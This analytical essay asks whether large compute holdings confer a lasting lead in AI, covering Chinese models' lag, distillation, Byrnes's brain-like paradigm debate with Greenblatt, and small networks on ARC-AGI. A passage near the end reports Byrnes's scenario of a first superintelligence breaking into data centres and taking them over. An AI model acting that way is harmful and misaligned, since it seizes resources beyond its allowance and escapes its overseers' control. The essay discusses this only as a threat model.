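Moonshot came close again in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that was then by far the largest open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself chose to publish, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

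Moonshot's compute is harder to estimate, because Epoch AI's estimates of holdings cover only five American developers. The closest comparison is with two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, which together spent less than a tenth as much on computing in 2025 as Anthropic did. Moonshot may have had more compute than those two, though, because a 2.8-trillion-parameter model requires a lot of it.

Amazon's table is a useful check on Moonshot's progress because it covers both public and private tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beats GPT-6 Astra on five of the nine public tests but is far behind on all three private ones. Moonshot's training data may have resembled the public tests, or Amazon's tasks may be longer and harder and so reveal a weakness that some public tests miss. Kimi also got less than half of Astra's score on two of the public coding tests, which suggests that difficulty is at least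 part of the explanation. Either way, someone who looked only at DeepSWE would conclude that a developer with far less compute had overtaken the leaders.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The best overall estimate comes from Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14.

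Other estimates differ because they compare different things. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough substitute:

- On the same index, open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026 (Epoch AI puts the difference at eight points).
- In cyber capabilities, they were six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
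- On public benchmarks they were four to six months behind, but on private ones eight to ten, as *How far behind are open models?* reports.

A gap measured in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. At the index's earlier pace of 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would be almost seven months. It was only four because the leaders had sped up. Followers can therefore seem to be catching up when the gap is measured in months, even if the difference in ability hasn't changed.

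Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models had largely closed. This can be consistent with a lag of several months, because when the best models all score close to the maximum on a test, their scores converge even if one developer got there half a year earlier.

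Is seven months what we would expect from the difference in compute? Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold. Their effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. A rival with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would be

log(10) / log(15) ≈ 0.85 years,

or about ten months, behind. A lag of seven months corresponds to an effective gap of 15^(7/12), which is only about fivefold. Chinese developers would then be making up a factor of about two from somewhere. If methods improve more slowly than threefold a year, as some of the evidence suggests, they are making up more than that. (The tenfold figure is itself uncertain, because it comes from company spending and not from the training runs of the best models.)

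### How much of it is distillation

Distillation from American models may be one source of that factor. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, when about four billion were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning to smaller models. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can narrow a tenfold compute gap several-fold but can't close it, partly because distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and less well in general.

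American developers have since made distillation harder, which gives a partial test. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters. One unnamed source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, distillation had been saving Z.AI work that it couldn't quickly do itself.

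But in the same month Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is true, at least some of the model's efficiency comes from Z.AI's own work. Outsiders will find the dispute hard to settle, because the American developers have a commercial interest in accusing their Chinese rivals of copying, and the Chinese developers have an interest in denying it.

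Chips are the other constraint. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. People who spoke to The Business Times said Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. If its release schedule depends mainly on compute, that would mean about half of its usable capacity is abroad.

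Doubling the interval between releases from six months to a year raises the average age of a developer's newest model from three months to six. Moonshot's average lag would therefore grow by three months even if each new model were as close to the frontier on its release day as before. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months, which would still be within the range since 2023.

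If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, that will not prove that compute decides everything, though people will probably cite it as proof. The chip rule arrived just as the safeguards against distillation were starting to work, so either could have widened the gap.

### When success comes before compute

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the best models and some of the largest compute holdings, which makes compute and results look closely linked. But they got much of that compute after their models had succeeded.

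OpenAI used only about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, a year after it launched ChatGPT. Two years later it used 17 times as many. Anthropic grew even faster from a smaller base:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8-fold |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7-fold |

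A forecast based on compute at the end of 2024 would have ranked DeepMind first, OpenAI second and Anthropic last. By July 2026, SemiAnalysis was ranking OpenAI and Anthropic equal first, with DeepMind well behind.

Customers funded this growth, along with investors who had seen the customer demand. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts, and in May it took over Colossus 1. The Colossus deal moved chips from a developer with weaker models to one with stronger models, so compute matched results more closely afterwards, even though no model had changed.

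This is reverse causation, because success attracts money, which buys compute. The compute probably still helps, since Anthropic presumably wouldn't have agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year for chips that made no difference. But a developer's compute today partly reflects how good its earlier models were. Whatever made those models good, such as its researchers or its early focus on coding, may still be improving its results, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute that improvement to the chips.

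The regression on 809 models avoids the simplest version of this problem, because a developer uses the compute to train a model before anyone can measure the model's score. But a successful model can still bring in the money for a larger successor. The developer term controls only for advantages that stay constant throughout the period, so if a company was getting better at research and richer at the same time, some of the gain from better research will be counted as an effect of compute.

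Success can itself bring a developer more compute, so the best comparison uses compute figures from before the result. To explain who led in mid-2026, a forecaster should use holdings from the end of 2024 or during 2025, when developers were planning and training those models. A forecaster should also estimate how fast each rival could turn a success into more chips. Judging by Anthropic's record, a developer with a very good product can multiply its compute nearly sixfold in a year.

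### Whether compute was necessary or sufficient

The largest compute holdings were not enough to produce the best model. Meta had the chips and wanted to lead, but it still fell behind in 2025. Google and Amazon are weaker evidence for this because much of their compute served other purposes.

Large compute holdings weren't necessary for strong results. OpenAI took the lead from a company with far more chips, and Anthropic caught up with OpenAI after starting 2025 with about half its compute. OpenAI's early lead did depend on concentrating the compute it had. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Meta didn't train a model with more compute than GPT-4 until Llama 3 405B, more than a year later.

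The record better fits a weaker condition, that developers have needed compute within a factor of two or three of the largest AI labs. No developer with around a tenth of the leaders' compute has led on Epoch AI's index since 2023. DeepSeek came closest, on some tests, in January 2025, and Moonshot's best model is still far behind on the hardest tasks. It is hard to say how much of this is due to compute alone, because the developers with less compute in these cases are nearly all Chinese and also differ from the leaders in how much they can pay researchers.

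The record also covers only about four years. All of these developers were training transformer language models during that time, and the only large change of method was the move to reasoning models.

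## How to test the claim against methods that might need little compute

The leading methods of the past four years all benefited from large amounts of compute, but the claim that large compute holdings give an advantage under every AI paradigm also covers methods nobody has invented yet. A single plausible method that needed few chips and gained little from more would refute it. The usual candidate is a method that learns the way the human brain does, since the brain runs on about 20 watts.

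### Byrnes's case for a brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a new AI paradigm that has yet to be discovered will need very little compute. He thinks language models will never be able to do some things, such as found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. He expects the new paradigm to be able to do this, probably in five to 25 years.

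Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He sees it as a mostly uniform learning algorithm, made of about 100 million similar units that start in a random state. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution changed it little between chimpanzees and people. Yet with that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that huge amounts of compute and engineering make up for its absence.

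He estimates that training a human-level system from scratch will take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which about 55 H100s could do in two weeks at 30% of their peak speed. He also estimates that a single gaming GPU could run the finished system at human speed. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one.

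Byrnes's second estimate is that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence, AI much better than people at nearly everything, will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. Language models reach a useful level quickly by imitating human writing, but he finds it unclear how they would get far beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess, so whatever brought it up to human level should also take it further. He expects brain-like AI to go from an obscure research topic to superintelligence in two years at most.

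The brain's existence is good evidence that some efficient learning algorithm is possible, but much weaker evidence for either number. Byrnes doesn't defend the compute estimate in the essay, and says it rests on his opinions about which computations the brain performs.

### How much computation an upbringing takes

Counting the brain's own operations gives a rough check. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, given the right software. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a human upbringing takes

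10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

A thousand chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, would need

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

That assumes the chips run at peak speed. At 30% of peak, the upbringing would take 39 days and cost about $1.9 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $4.6 million at the $5 that SpaceX asked for H200s in late 2026. A developer that uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model could run a hundred such upbringings with the same compute.

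The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Byrnes's figure is 50 times lower. Carlsmith gave a small chance to the brain needing more than 10²¹ FLOP per second, in which case an upbringing would take a million times as much compute, more than anyone has today.

Memory is also a problem for Byrnes's idea that a single gaming GPU could do the brain's job. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections between its cells, and storing one byte for each would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. Byrnes can be right only if a program can do the same job with far fewer stored numbers than the brain has connections.

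The calculation also leaves out evolution, which produced a newborn's learning algorithm over hundreds of millions of years. Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed about how much this matters. One called evolution an extremely wasteful search method, and another replied that evolution also had far more data than a single lifetime provides.

Researchers may be able to do the search using small models and what they know about the brain, as Byrnes expects. But if they had to test 10,000 designs at full scale, with 10²⁴ operations for each, the search would take 10²⁸ operations. With chips running at 30% of peak speed, a developer with a million chips could finish in about a year, while one with a thousand chips would need about a thousand years.

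### Objections, and Byrnes's answers

In a reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised the most important objection for judging a compute lead. He expects somebody to have an inefficient version of the new method before anybody has an efficient one. If the first working version needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human upbringing, it needs 10²⁷ FLOP. A million chips running at 30% of peak could do that in 39 days, but a thousand would take more than a century.

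Greenblatt therefore thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, a developer with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers could also make an early version useful sooner by combining it with language models or training it on human data. He adds that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took years of work to reach their current abilities.

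Byrnes replied that imitation would hold back a brain-like system. For example, if Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words would get in her way. He also thinks an unfinished version of such a system will attract little attention, because language models can already do everything it will do. He compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played quite well but used the wrong approach. Greenblatt answered that this comparison supports his own view, because it suggests that language models will first automate much human work and that the new method will then beat people by using vast computing resources.

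They disagree mainly about whether a half-finished version of the method would be useful. If it is, developers with large compute holdings have a reason to scale it up, and they get the first powerful system. If it isn't, nobody will use 10²⁷ FLOP on it, and a small group might finish the method before anyone else is interested. Another commenter supported Greenblatt's side by arguing that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to help, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separately useful parts. Someone replied by comparing copying the brain to copying a modern steam engine. People developed the engine through cruder versions that all worked, but someone who copies it piece by piece may get nothing from it until the last piece is in place.

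A more common objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes answered in 2025 that ideas can stay undiscovered despite large rewards, citing the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a $1 million prize for its proof. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. The example still supports his point, since the problem was open for over 160 years, but AI's role in the proof is evidence against his expectation that language models would remain ordinary research tools, comparable to code editors. If language models can help solve problems like that, they may also help find the new paradigm, and the developers with the most chips can run the most models to search for it.

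Byrnes has not changed his main view in 2026. In February he revised *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, partly to answer Greenblatt's point about years of slow improvement. He argues that, apart from the transformer itself and the correction to its training recipe, better learning algorithms have made language models less than ten times as efficient since 2018. One of his examples is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for $73, when GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could be made up as follows:

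6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600.

If learning algorithms usually get close to their best efficiency quickly, a brain-like one might too. Byrnes calls this weak evidence and says he is not an expert on training language models. He still expects the next paradigm to need very little compute, and in a note added to the original essay in July 2026 he repeats that the slow improvement of language models is a poor guide to it. But he no longer says that language models will plateau, only that they will never match a brain in some respects.

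### What a large fleet would still buy

Even if Byrnes is right about training, a developer could still use extra chips to run experiments, build larger versions and run more copies. Suppose one developer, Large, has a million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and another, Small, has a thousand of the same chips.

Large can do a thousand training runs side by side, each with a different design, in the 12 days that Small needs to do one using all its compute. If Sutskever is right that research needs only modest compute, this advantage is less valuable, but Large would still find out much sooner which changes help.

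Large could also train a bigger system than Small can. Byrnes himself lists more neurons and higher speed among the ways to improve on the brain. Greenblatt expects that, once AI matches the best people at a task, each tenfold increase in compute will add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. A thousandfold increase would then add 3.6 standard deviations, the difference between an average person and the best of about 6,000 people. Greenblatt bases this forecast partly on Go programs, so it may be far off for other kinds of work.

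The advantage in running copies is the easiest to calculate. If one copy at human speed needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it occupies one chip, so Small can run a thousand copies and Large can run a million. A more efficient version of the method wouldn't narrow this thousandfold gap if both developers had it, because both would gain by the same factor.

A thousand times as many copies won't always bring a thousand times the benefit. If the copies serve customers or search software for security flaws, the benefit should be close to proportional as long as there is more work to do. On a single research problem, they would get in each other's way, as people do. On a task with a performance ceiling, Small's thousand copies may already be enough to reach it.

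Training that needs little compute doesn't by itself make large compute holdings worthless. Small can then have the same kind of system as Large, but Large can still do a thousand times as much work, which gives it the advantage in a contest that depends on the amount of work done.

### When the extra chips would come too late

Large gets none of these benefits until it has the method. If Small keeps the method secret, the result depends on whether Small can gain a decisive lead, one that no rival can reverse, before the secret gets out and Large has had time to copy the method.

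Suppose Small needs six months to gain a decisive lead and Large needs two months to copy the method. Rivals took about two months to release their first previews after o1. If the secret comes out after one month, Large has the method by month three and can use its million chips against Small's thousand for the remaining three months. If it comes out after five months, Large won't have the method until month seven, a month after Small has gained its decisive lead.

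Byrnes expects little warning before superintelligence arrives, partly because a group that needs few chips doesn't have to impress investors, and its engineers would rather improve the system than turn it into a product. He thinks superintelligence may arrive while the developers are still testing, before anyone outside has used the system.

But he also says the researchers working towards the new paradigm experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. If they keep publishing, large developers can read the same papers, and if a method takes few person-years to finish, large developers would finish it quickly too. The danger to Large is therefore greatest if a small group publishes the early, unimpressive work and then stops publishing just before the last step.

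Small may also be able to get more chips during its lead. If a copy can do $100 of work an hour on a chip that rents for $5 an hour, its income can rent 20 chips. But selling that work openly would reveal that something new exists. In Byrnes's more alarming version, the first superintelligence breaks into data centres and takes them over instead of renting chips. Large's fleet would then help whoever built the first superintelligence, and the fleet's security would matter more than its size.

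None of this is likely enough to forecast in detail. But anyone who claims that large compute holdings give an advantage under every paradigm has to show that this can't happen, and the arguments against Byrnes show only that it is less likely than he thinks.

### Small networks on the ARC-AGI puzzles

A few networks that need little compute have already competed with large models on the same test, ARC-AGI. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025*, the puzzles need no language or specialised knowledge. This favours small networks, because most of what a large model has learned doesn't help. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, is harder, but at least two ordinary people solved each puzzle.

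In October 2025 Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, presented the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both in the form of numbers. The same two-layer network updates the notes several times, then revises the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. Training took about three days on four H100s, which would cost less than $600 at $2 an hour. These are the scores that Jolicoeur-Martineau compared, in percent:

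| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini (high) | not public | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7 | 16.0 |

The small network beat several well-known models, but Grok 4, which xAI had released three months earlier, scored twice as high on the harder test. People who cited only the models it beat overstated the threat to large developers.

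The parameter count also understates how much compute the network needs, because it processes each puzzle many times and in up to 1,000 rotated, shifted or recoloured versions. If the hardware ran at 30% of its peak speed, training took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, almost eight times what "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, used in total. That is still about 13,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

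ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the contest, trained its own copy of the small network and measured 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2, at $2.10 per puzzle on the latter. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per puzzle, as Chollet and colleagues report, so the much larger model was better and cheaper to use. Google spreads the cost of training Gemini over all its users, whereas the small network has to train on the puzzles it will face. Gemini reached 54%, at $31 per puzzle, with software from the company Poetiq that made it check and revise its answers.

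Developers with little compute kept up at first. The winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, using a small model trained on many artificial puzzles. But in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### Whether the small networks learned a general method

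A method that needs little compute weakens a compute lead only if it works on more than the task its inventors chose. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the 27-million-parameter predecessor of the Tiny Recursive Model. HRM's developers credited its results to a design inspired by the brain. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of it. When the testers trained HRM on nothing but the examples from the test puzzles, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of its ability therefore came from training on those particular puzzles, and it couldn't attempt a puzzle whose label it hadn't seen in training.

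The Tiny Recursive Model has the same weakness. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave it the usual puzzles with blank or random labels, and its score dropped from 40% to zero. They also found that almost 11 of the 40 points came from voting across 1,000 versions of each puzzle. Repeated revision, the idea the model is named after, added little when the trained model was run, since the first round alone scored 38%.

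A tiny recursive model therefore needs new training for new puzzles. The original training run needed far more compute than the contest allowed, so McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, first trained a version on 1,280 public puzzles for 48 hours on four H100s. That version could then adapt to unseen puzzles within the contest's compute limit, and it scored 6.67% on ARC-AGI-2. This made the model more flexible, but only for puzzles of one kind.

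The small network is a counterexample to the idea that a larger model is always better. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, Jolicoeur-Martineau found that a two-layer network solved 87% and a four-layer network only 80%, with about the same amount of calculation. Running the two-layer network for more steps than the best setting didn't help either. The larger network probably did worse because it memorised its small set of training puzzles instead of learning how to solve them.

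A developer with a million chips could have used them to generate more training puzzles, as the contest winners did on a smaller scale, or to train a different kind of model, which is how the large developers overtook this network. It could not have used them simply to make the network bigger.
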